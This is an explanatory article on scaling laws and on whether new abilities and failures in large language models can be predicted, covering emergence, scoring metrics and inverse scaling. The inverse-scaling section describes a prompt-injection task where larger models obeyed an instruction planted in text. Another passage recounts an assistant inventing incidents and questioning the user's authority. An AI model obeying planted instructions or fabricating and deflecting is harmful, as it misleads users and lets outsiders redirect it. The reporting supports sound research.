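# Predicting new abilities and failures in large generative models

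## Scaling laws, test scores and the meaning of a qualitative change

Large generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, code or other material after training on very large collections of examples. The best known are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For years developers improved them mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computation. As the models grow in this way, their average error falls along a smooth curve, and a short formula fitted to small models gives a fair estimate of the error of a larger one. Specific abilities have been much harder to predict. Larger models could do arithmetic or write working programs where smaller ones had failed almost completely. They also failed in new ways, such as confabulating, which means producing fluent, plausible statements that are false.

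Here, a qualitative change means that a model shows a kind of behaviour, useful or harmful, that smaller or earlier models did not. Developers want to know about such changes before they pay for a large model, and governments want some warning of dangerous ones. How far anyone could have anticipated these changes depends a good deal on what the smooth scaling curve measures and on what people mean by "predictable".

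### Training a model to predict text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It calculates these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. According to an explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, programmers specify only this learning procedure. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand, so developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training.

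Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in ten gives 2.30. Researchers average this over a large body of text, usually text kept out of the training data, and report the result in nats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

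In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers add post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the main post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, which uses more computation per question.

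Loss, as the term is used here, applies only to pretraining. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Much of what makes a current model useful or harmful therefore arises after pretraining, the stage that the classic scaling laws describe.

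### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the form that has since become standard:

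L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because the beginning of a sentence does not fix how the sentence will go on.
- A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training.
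- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate, together with E, from finished training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The last two terms together make up the reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove.

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the unrounded constants, the formula's size term is 0.053 for Gopher and 0.085 for Chinchilla, and its data term is 0.221 for Gopher and 0.142 for Chinchilla. The predicted losses are 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla. The smaller model does better because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size.

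The law can also be written in terms of computation, which is what developers pay for. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. The best way to divide a fixed C between model size and data is to reach the point where a little more computation on either would reduce the loss equally. With that split, both terms shrink at the same rate as C grows, and the reducible loss falls as C to the power −ab/(a+b), as *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) restates.

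The exponents in these laws are small, so it takes a large increase in computation to reduce loss substantially. Suppose reducible loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computation multiplies reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times the computation reduces it by about 21%. Halving it would take 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times as much.

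The exponent of 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula had no floor, so it applied to the whole loss. The constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give an exponent near 0.15 for the reducible part alone, which means that ten times the computation removes about 30% of that part. For a model like Chinchilla, the reducible part is only 0.23 nats out of 1.92, so the gain is about 0.07 nats, less than 4% of the total.

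"Law" is a strong word for these formulas. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a scaling law a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions give different slopes. The two founding studies disagreed about how to use additional computation. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues advised a model 5.5 times larger with 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised multiplying both by a little over three. Lourie and colleagues report that Porian and colleagues later traced the disagreement to details of method, such as which parameters to count and how to tune models of different sizes. The fitted constants are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the Hoffmann formula to 240 of the original data points and put the constant B at 2,085 instead of 410.7, with a standard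 error of nearly 1,300.

The form of the formula is itself an approximation, because it adds the size term to the data term as if the two did not interact. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found it accurate in the middle of their range but wrong by several percent where a model was very large or very small for its data. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power corrected most of the error. Fitting old runs is also easier than forecasting new ones. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the formula described the full data of Hoffmann and colleagues well, but did worse when they fitted it to runs that used little computation and tested it on runs that used up to fifty times as much.

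A scaling law also holds for one way of training, on one kind of text. It differs from a trend over time, which mixes growth in scale with improvements in method. Such trends became public in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI released figures for 13 base models, all measured on the same body of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

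### From loss to a test score

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can do specific tasks, such as adding numbers or answering medical questions. Researchers call these downstream tasks. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only about 2% below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Nobody could have used the formula to predict a gain of seven points rather than one or twenty.

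A model can gain an ability without a visible change in its loss, mainly because loss is an average over all the tokens it predicts. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes any single task as a "tiny slice" of what a model can produce. Suppose one token in ten thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing these digits at random to getting every one right. Its loss on those tokens drops from 2.30 to 0, but its average loss drops by only about 0.0002, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

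Scoring adds a second difficulty. Many tests use exact match, which gives credit only for a wholly correct answer. If the right answer is 1357, a model that writes 1356 scores zero, the same as one that writes nonsense. Multiple-choice accuracy is also all-or-nothing, because the model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Continuous metrics give partial credit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses two of them. Token edit distance counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, so 1356 is wrong by one if each digit is a token. The Brier score subtracts 1 from the probability on the right option and 0 from the probability on each of the others, then adds up the squares of the results, so lower is better.

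Any score also needs to be compared with its chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. This is 25% on a test with four options per question and practically zero on a sum with a four-digit answer. A score of 28% on a hundred four-option questions doesn't show that a model is doing better than guessing, since luck alone often moves such a score by four points.

All-or-nothing scoring can give a model different scores on a question even when its probability for the right answer is the same. Suppose a model gives the right option on a four-option question a probability of 0.40. It gets the point if the wrong options have 0.20 each, but not if they have 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. The Brier score changes only from 0.48 to 0.575.

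Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much predictability is lost when model outputs are converted into benchmark scores. Using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how closely the score on each question followed the computation spent on pretraining. On a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer followed computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability on the listed options, so that the score also depended on the wrong options, that share fell to about 40%. Converting to accuracy lowered it further, and using the Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore it. Partial credit alone is therefore not enough to make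 scores predictable, because a forecaster would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale.

Loss is still related to ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, so long as they trained on the same data. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on MMLU and a similar test began to improve only once loss had dropped below a certain value, and that this held for continuous metrics too. Loss may be a decent guide to how far along a model is, but researchers have to learn which score goes with which loss from models already tested, and they have nothing to learn from if no model has yet shown the ability.

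### Four meanings of "predictable"

People who call a model's abilities predictable, or unpredictable, can have at least four different things in mind:

1. That performance will improve: a larger model will do better than a smaller one, on average or on a given test.
2. At what scale an ability appears: how large a model must be, or how much training it needs, before it can do the task.
3. How suddenly it appears: whether scores climb gradually or sit near chance and then shoot up.
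4. What the ability will be: which new kind of behaviour will turn up, including kinds that nobody has thought to test.

Whether a change is abrupt is a separate question from whether it is predictable. Water freezes abruptly but at a predictable temperature, while a small child's vocabulary grows gradually but parents can't predict the next words. The same distinction applies to models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On six tasks that showed emergence, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell steadily as models grew, even among small models whose test scores were near chance. They add that this early improvement did not let them predict the scale at which the scores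 would rise.

Predicting when a score will rise does not help with abilities that no test measures. Wei and colleagues concede that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks a language model can perform, and CSET remarks that nobody can predict capabilities they did not think to measure. The idea of a qualitative change is hardest to define for these unmeasured abilities. Researchers can extrapolate a test score, though not always accurately, but whether a behaviour is new in kind is a judgement that people often make only after they have seen it.

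There are four competing views on how predictable new abilities are. Ganguli and colleagues hold that overall performance is predictable but specific abilities are not. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo hold that sudden jumps in test scores come mainly from how researchers score answers. A third view is that some jumps reflect real transitions in what a network learns. A fourth is that researchers could forecast many abilities in advance if they measured smaller models better.

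## The view that overall performance is predictable and specific abilities are not

Ganguli and colleagues, a group of researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published their argument in 2022, when the largest language models had a few hundred billion parameters. It consists of four claims:

- Smooth general scaling: loss on a broad range of text falls predictably with scale, and scores on many tasks improve along with it, on average.
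- Abrupt specific scaling: the score on a particular task can stay low over a wide range of sizes and then shoot up.
- Open-ended inputs: people can give a model any text on any subject, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it.
- Open-ended outputs: even for a given model and a given question, it is hard to know in advance what the model will write.

### Smooth averages and abrupt exceptions

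Scaling laws for loss support the claim that overall performance is predictable. Ganguli and colleagues also tested a commercially valuable task, recommending films. They gave models of different sizes a person's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, and asked for that person's rating of another film on a scale of one to five. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had reached 0.82. They extended the trend and estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, over a thousand times more than any language model they listed. Even a discouraging forecast like this is useful, because a company can use it to decide against spending the money.

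Ganguli and colleagues use the weather to explain how abrupt changes in specific abilities can coexist with smooth changes in overall performance. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day, because single days vary much more than averages do. A model's loss is also an average, and a single task contributes too little to change it visibly, as in the earlier example of a model that learns to do sums. This argument shows only that sudden jumps are possible. Ganguli and colleagues say it is not clear when or why the jumps happen, and they rely on three cases to show that they do happen.

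The first case is addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes worked examples before the question. They tested the models on 2,000 random problems for each type of sum and counted only exactly correct answers. On three-digit addition, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1%, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. Memorisation does not explain the result, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems in the training data. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

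The second case is DeepMind's Gopher on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that the full model beat the smaller ones on 55 of the 57 subjects. The exceptions were abstract algebra and high school mathematics, which Rae and colleagues took to mean that larger models were unlikely to pick up these subjects spontaneously. Later models were very good at high school mathematics, but by then developers had changed the training as well as the scale.

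The third case concerns Google models that write short computer programs. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the share of generated programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 137 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. This case is the weakest of the three. In the original experiment, reported in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had each model write 80 programs per problem and scored the results in two ways. Ganguli and colleagues quote the less predictable measure, the share of individual programs that worked. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 80 attempts rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, to about 60%.

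The first measure shows how reliable an ability has become, while the second detects it when it is still rare. A model that writes a working program 1% of the time has a 55% chance of at least one success in 80 attempts, and at 5% the chance is 98%. Austin and colleagues could have forecast fairly well what share of the problems a larger model would solve at least once, but not how often it would get them right.

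### Abilities that nobody had tested for

The claim about open-ended inputs holds even if abilities improve gradually. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that they could get the game to discuss any topic, which meant its developers had unintentionally released a general-purpose model.

Ganguli and colleagues' main example was predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years, a task they thought nobody should give to a language model. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had used the same records to examine COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants for risk. Each prompt contained 50 examples with known outcomes, followed by a description of a new defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. The researchers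 compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

Accuracy rose with model size, reaching 63% for the largest model (52 billion parameters), compared with 66% for COMPAS. Racial bias also rose, as measured by the ratio of the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants. For the largest model, this ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when it included race, compared with 1.92 for COMPAS. The results on bias depend on the measure, however. The largest model had a lower false positive rate than COMPAS for both groups, and the ratio between accuracy for Black and white defendants showed no clear trend with model size. Ganguli and colleagues also warn that records of this kind contain many errors.

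The experiment is good evidence that a model can acquire a harmful ability without its developer noticing, but not that such abilities are impossible to foresee. The difficulty was in thinking to test for the ability. Accuracy improved gradually, so anyone who had thought to test for it could have measured the trend on smaller models.

Ganguli and colleagues illustrate open-ended outputs with a conversation between a user and an assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter model. When the user asked it to say something offensive, the assistant listed offences by other AI systems. IBM's Watson and Microsoft's chatbot Tay did run into trouble after their release, but the assistant gave the wrong year and incident for Watson and the wrong incident for Tay. When the user asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned the user's authority. A single conversation cannot show how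 often the assistant made things up or why.

The researchers did measure a trend for another kind of bad output, rude or disrespectful text. They had models of each size continue 1,000 prompts, 25 times each, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Average toxicity rose with model size, and the trend was as smooth as the one for loss, although nobody could have predicted a particular insult. The weather analogy therefore applies to harms as well.

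### Emergent abilities and BIG-bench

Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues collected many more cases of what they call emergent abilities. They adapted the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about how changes in quantity can produce changes in quality. They looked for tasks on which models scored close to chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it.

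A model's failure can mislead experts about its cause. The Word in Context test checks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected that the problem was GPT-3's design, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

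Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in methods for improving a model's performance. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only once training computation reached about 10^23 operations, or very roughly 100 billion parameters. In one early study, fine-tuning on written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. A developer who tried either method on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

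Many of their examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers from many institutions. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of these tasks by hand. Some improved smoothly with scale, some were emergent, and some stayed flat, with every model near chance. Another 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because they had too few questions to give a clear result. They labelled a task emergent only if two of them agreed, though they admit that "near chance" is partly a matter of judgement.

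They then checked whether a task's subject predicted how performance on it would change, and found no clear pattern. The subjects with the highest shares of emergent tasks included analogies, truthfulness and emotional understanding. Arithmetic had a fairly low share, even though it had supplied some of the first and best-known examples of emergence. The flat tasks could still become emergent, but nothing in the analysis indicated which would improve next, or when.

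Factors other than size also affect when an ability appears. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. The size at which an ability appears in one family of models is therefore a poor predictor of the size at which it will appear in another.

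In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested whether BIG-bench results can be predicted. They collected 56,143 scores from 51 models and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, its size, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On scores set aside at random, its predictions accounted for more than 95% of the variation. It did almost as well on emergent tasks (94%) as on the rest (95%).

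This result is a weaker reply to Wei and colleagues than it looks, because the network had an advantage that a forecaster lacks. One of its best-predicted tasks was a type of arithmetic on which scores jump sharply. Ye and colleagues think the network had learned about the jump from records of other models, or of the same model with a different number of examples. When they held back combinations of whole model families and whole tasks, the figure fell to 86%, and larger models were harder to predict throughout. The study shows that jumps recur in similar places across models, so the first model's jump helps predict the others, but the study does not help predict that first jump.

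Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition also assumes that forecasting means extending the curve of test scores. An ability that is unpredictable by that method might be predictable by another. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the subject, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under all-or-nothing scoring but gradually under a finer measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the 2022 definition, but notes that critics dispute the suddenness because of how abilities are scored.

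### Scores that fall as models grow

A forecaster can also get the direction of a change wrong. In 2022 a group of researchers set up the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that it drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won prizes. People found the winning tasks easy: human checkers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the examples they saw. McKenzie and colleagues traced the failures to four likely causes:

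- Memorised text overrides the instructions. Told to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder".
- The model copies human errors. On a simple form of logical inference that people often get wrong, accuracy fell from near 100% in small models to near zero in large ones. Every correct answer in this set was "Yes", so a shift towards answering "No" would be enough to produce the whole drop.
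- The model does an easier task than the one in the question. Asked what a beagle is not, small models guessed, while larger ones tended to choose "dog".
- The worked examples contain a misleading pattern. In one task, every good bet in the examples had won and every bad one had lost, and larger models went on to judge a new bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

They awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because many submissions did not convincingly show that the failure would matter in the real world.

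Many of these trends did not continue at larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. Its largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Scores on six tasks fell and then rose again, four continued to fall, and one rose throughout. With one worked example in the prompt, the four falling trends became flat or U-shaped. They suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier distracting one, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and large models can ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

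The recovery was often partial. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was nearly perfect on the logic task but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the task with altered sayings.

On one task the reversal went the other way, with performance improving up to about 10^21 training operations and then getting worse. The prompt told the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them, but the last sentence contained an instruction, which larger models began to follow. Someone who had looked only at the smaller models would have concluded that the problem was going away. Planting instructions in this way is called prompt injection, and it is a security problem for any product that feeds a model text from strangers. Here the failure arose from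 a useful ability, following instructions.

### Wide gaps between model sizes

Scoring aside, the evidence for sudden jumps is limited because developers trained only a few sizes of each model, and the largest was often many times bigger than the next largest. The table shows these gaps for four of the best-known cases, using the model sizes and training computation that Wei and colleagues list.

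| Test | Smaller model | Next larger model | Increase in parameters | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3, 13 billion: 8% | GPT-3, 175 billion: 80% | 13 times | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher, 7 billion: near chance | Gopher, 280 billion: 60% | 39 times | 43 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 62 billion: near chance | PaLM, 540 billion: above chance | 9 times | 9 times |
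| Writing programs | Google, 68 billion: 6% | Google, 137 billion: 13% | 2 times | Probably about 5 times |

Training computation probably rose almost fivefold in the last row, which looks like an exception only because the model just doubled in size. The Google models seem to belong to the LaMDA family, and the largest LaMDA model trained on more than twice as much text as the one before it.

With gaps this wide, a steep but smooth rise looks the same as a sudden break. For example, an S-shaped (logistic) curve of addition scores against the logarithm of model size can pass through 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. That curve gives a little under 1% at 2.7 billion, in line with the published results, and 23% at 30 billion and 45% at 60 billion. OpenAI published no GPT-3 models of those last two sizes, so it is unclear from the scores whether the ability arrived gradually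 or all at once. The U-shaped results have the same problem, because they rest on four sizes of PaLM, and the second-smallest had used more than a hundred times as much computation as the smallest.

The best-known cases of abrupt improvement are also a selection from a larger set of results. In the same study of GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tested the models on restoring five kinds of scrambled word. Scores on most of them improved smoothly with size, and no model could restore reversed words. These results do not contradict Ganguli and colleagues, who claim only that abilities sometimes appear abruptly. But three striking examples do not show how often this happens.

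Even if the true curve was smooth, it would have been hard to forecast from the smaller models. Suppose someone in 2020 knew only that GPT-3 models scored 0.9% at 2.7 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion. (The first figure is an assumption, since the published one is "less than 1%".) A straight line against the logarithm of size predicts a score of 20% at 175 billion. An S-shaped curve predicts 78%, and a power law reaches 100% at about 80 billion. All three fit the two smaller models' scores perfectly, but only the S-shaped curve comes close to the 80% that GPT-3 achieved at 175 billion.

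That forecaster could also have seen that the 13-billion-parameter model already got about half of the two-digit sums right, so it had clearly begun to learn addition, even though it failed at nearly all of the three-digit ones. This would not have been enough to predict the larger model's score, but it would have made a score near zero seem unlikely.

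## The view that sudden jumps come from how answers are scored

Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University argued in 2023 that scoring methods such as exact match produce most of the sudden jumps that other researchers had reported. On their account, models improve gradually, and the jump appears when researchers give the output an all-or-nothing score. They add two lesser causes: tests with too few questions to detect a small model's rare successes, and too few large models to show how performance changes with size.

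### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

Suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability that it gives to the right token, p, then rises smoothly too. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long. (L stands for length here, not for loss.) If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

- The chance that the whole answer is right, which is the expected exact-match score, is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.
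- The expected number of wrong tokens, which is roughly the token edit distance, is L × (1 − p).

As p rises, the number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, but the exact-match score stays near zero for a long way and then climbs steeply. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match on the whole answer (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
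| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. On ten-token answers, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes an average of two errors per answer and adds about three points to the score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two errors, but adds about 32 points. The score also falls as answers get longer. At p = 0.9, a model scores 90% on one-token answers and about 0.5% on 50-token answers.

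Current models show the same effect of length. *StepBench* (2026) tests how well AI models understand practical procedures, partly by asking them to put given steps in the right order. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol got the order exactly right 86.8% of the time with two steps, but only 33.1% of the time with nine or more. Its partial-credit score, based on edit distance, fell much less, from 86.8 to 76.6.

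The formula explains how a smooth curve can look like a jump, but the curve still has to be steep. Under the formula, the total loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the score. When GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with a thirteenfold increase in size, this loss therefore fell from 2.5 to 0.22, a factor of about eleven. For the same increase in size, the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gives a factor of only about 1.2 for text in general. If the formula is roughly right, GPT-3's loss on addition fell far faster than its overall loss, and nobody could have predicted that rate from the general scaling law.

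### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores jumped suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was steady, so the difference between the two curves came entirely from the scoring.

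They also made the tests larger. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, which makes it look completely incapable. With more questions, every model in the family scored above chance even under exact match, and scores fell as answers got longer, roughly as p^L implies. However, they tested only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so the results don't prove that the improvement was smooth.

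The second test used published results from BIG-bench, where Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, had labelled emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of them appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, and only 4 of the 39 metrics in use showed any. The 92% would be less striking if most tasks used those two metrics anyway, so a better check is to change the metric and keep the task and the models the same. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had jumped in multiple-choice accuracy, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites other sharp transitions that remain under continuous metrics.

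BIG-bench also gives researchers many chances to find a jump by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten families of models, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations. Someone who searches that many curves for sudden rises will probably find a few that are only noise.

For the third test, the researchers created jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One set of networks compressed small photographs and reconstructed them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped sharply. Other networks learned to classify handwritten characters. Their accuracy rose steadily with size, but it jumped if the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly. These experiments prove that scoring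 alone can produce a jump, but they don't prove that it caused any particular jump in a language model.

Some readers, and at times the researchers themselves, have drawn broader conclusions. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." According to CSET, the US House Science Committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had debunked the 2022 paper. In the conference version of the Stanford paper, Schaeffer and colleagues write more cautiously that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They also weakened their preprint's conclusion that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities, saying instead that the choice can explain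 them.

### Multiple-choice questions and the wrong options

The p^L formula applies to answers that a model writes out in full. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others, so a jump there needs a different explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* offers a general one, in which a model's underlying score rises continuously but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. For a multiple-choice question, the threshold is the highest probability given to any wrong option. If the right option's probability passes this threshold on many questions at about the same model size, the score on the whole test jumps.

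In the 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and a larger team studied what happens to the wrong options as models grow. Loss on the right answer does not track them, because it depends only on the right answer's probability. Suppose two models must name the capital of Australia. The small model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.02 and "Sydney" 0.01, and spreads the remainder over thousands of other words. The larger model has learned that the answer should be an Australian city, and gives "Canberra" 0.10 and "Sydney" 0.12. The loss improves from 3.9 to 2.3, but the mark drops from 1 to 0 because the larger model ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra".

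Schaeffer and colleagues found that as models get larger, the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but only loosely. Among questions with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not simply cancel out these differences, because a wrong option affects accuracy only where it can compete with the right one. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but did not establish whether such trends would hold for larger models.

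The Brier score did not restore predictability, which also qualifies the 2023 paper's claim that continuous metrics were probably better for forecasting. But the follow-up covered only models with up to 13 billion parameters, and it did not estimate how far off a forecast for a whole test would be.

### Tasks made of many steps

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts the Stanford team's mathematics but not the conclusion that all emergent abilities are mirages. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply over a narrow range of heights. Someone who plots the height will see no sudden change, yet the athlete has gone from failing at hurdles to clearing them. Barak thinks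 many real tasks are like this, especially those that involve reasoning, because they require a model to get a series of steps right and one mistake can make everything that follows wrong.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to steps instead of tokens to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If the model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, gives the model the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long.

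All of this assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that they are not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline because a model can recover from a mistake, and one mistake can lead to others. Experiments have found departures from the formula in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one after another and asked for a running total. The models' accuracy on single steps fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier steps. Making the models larger did not fix this, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

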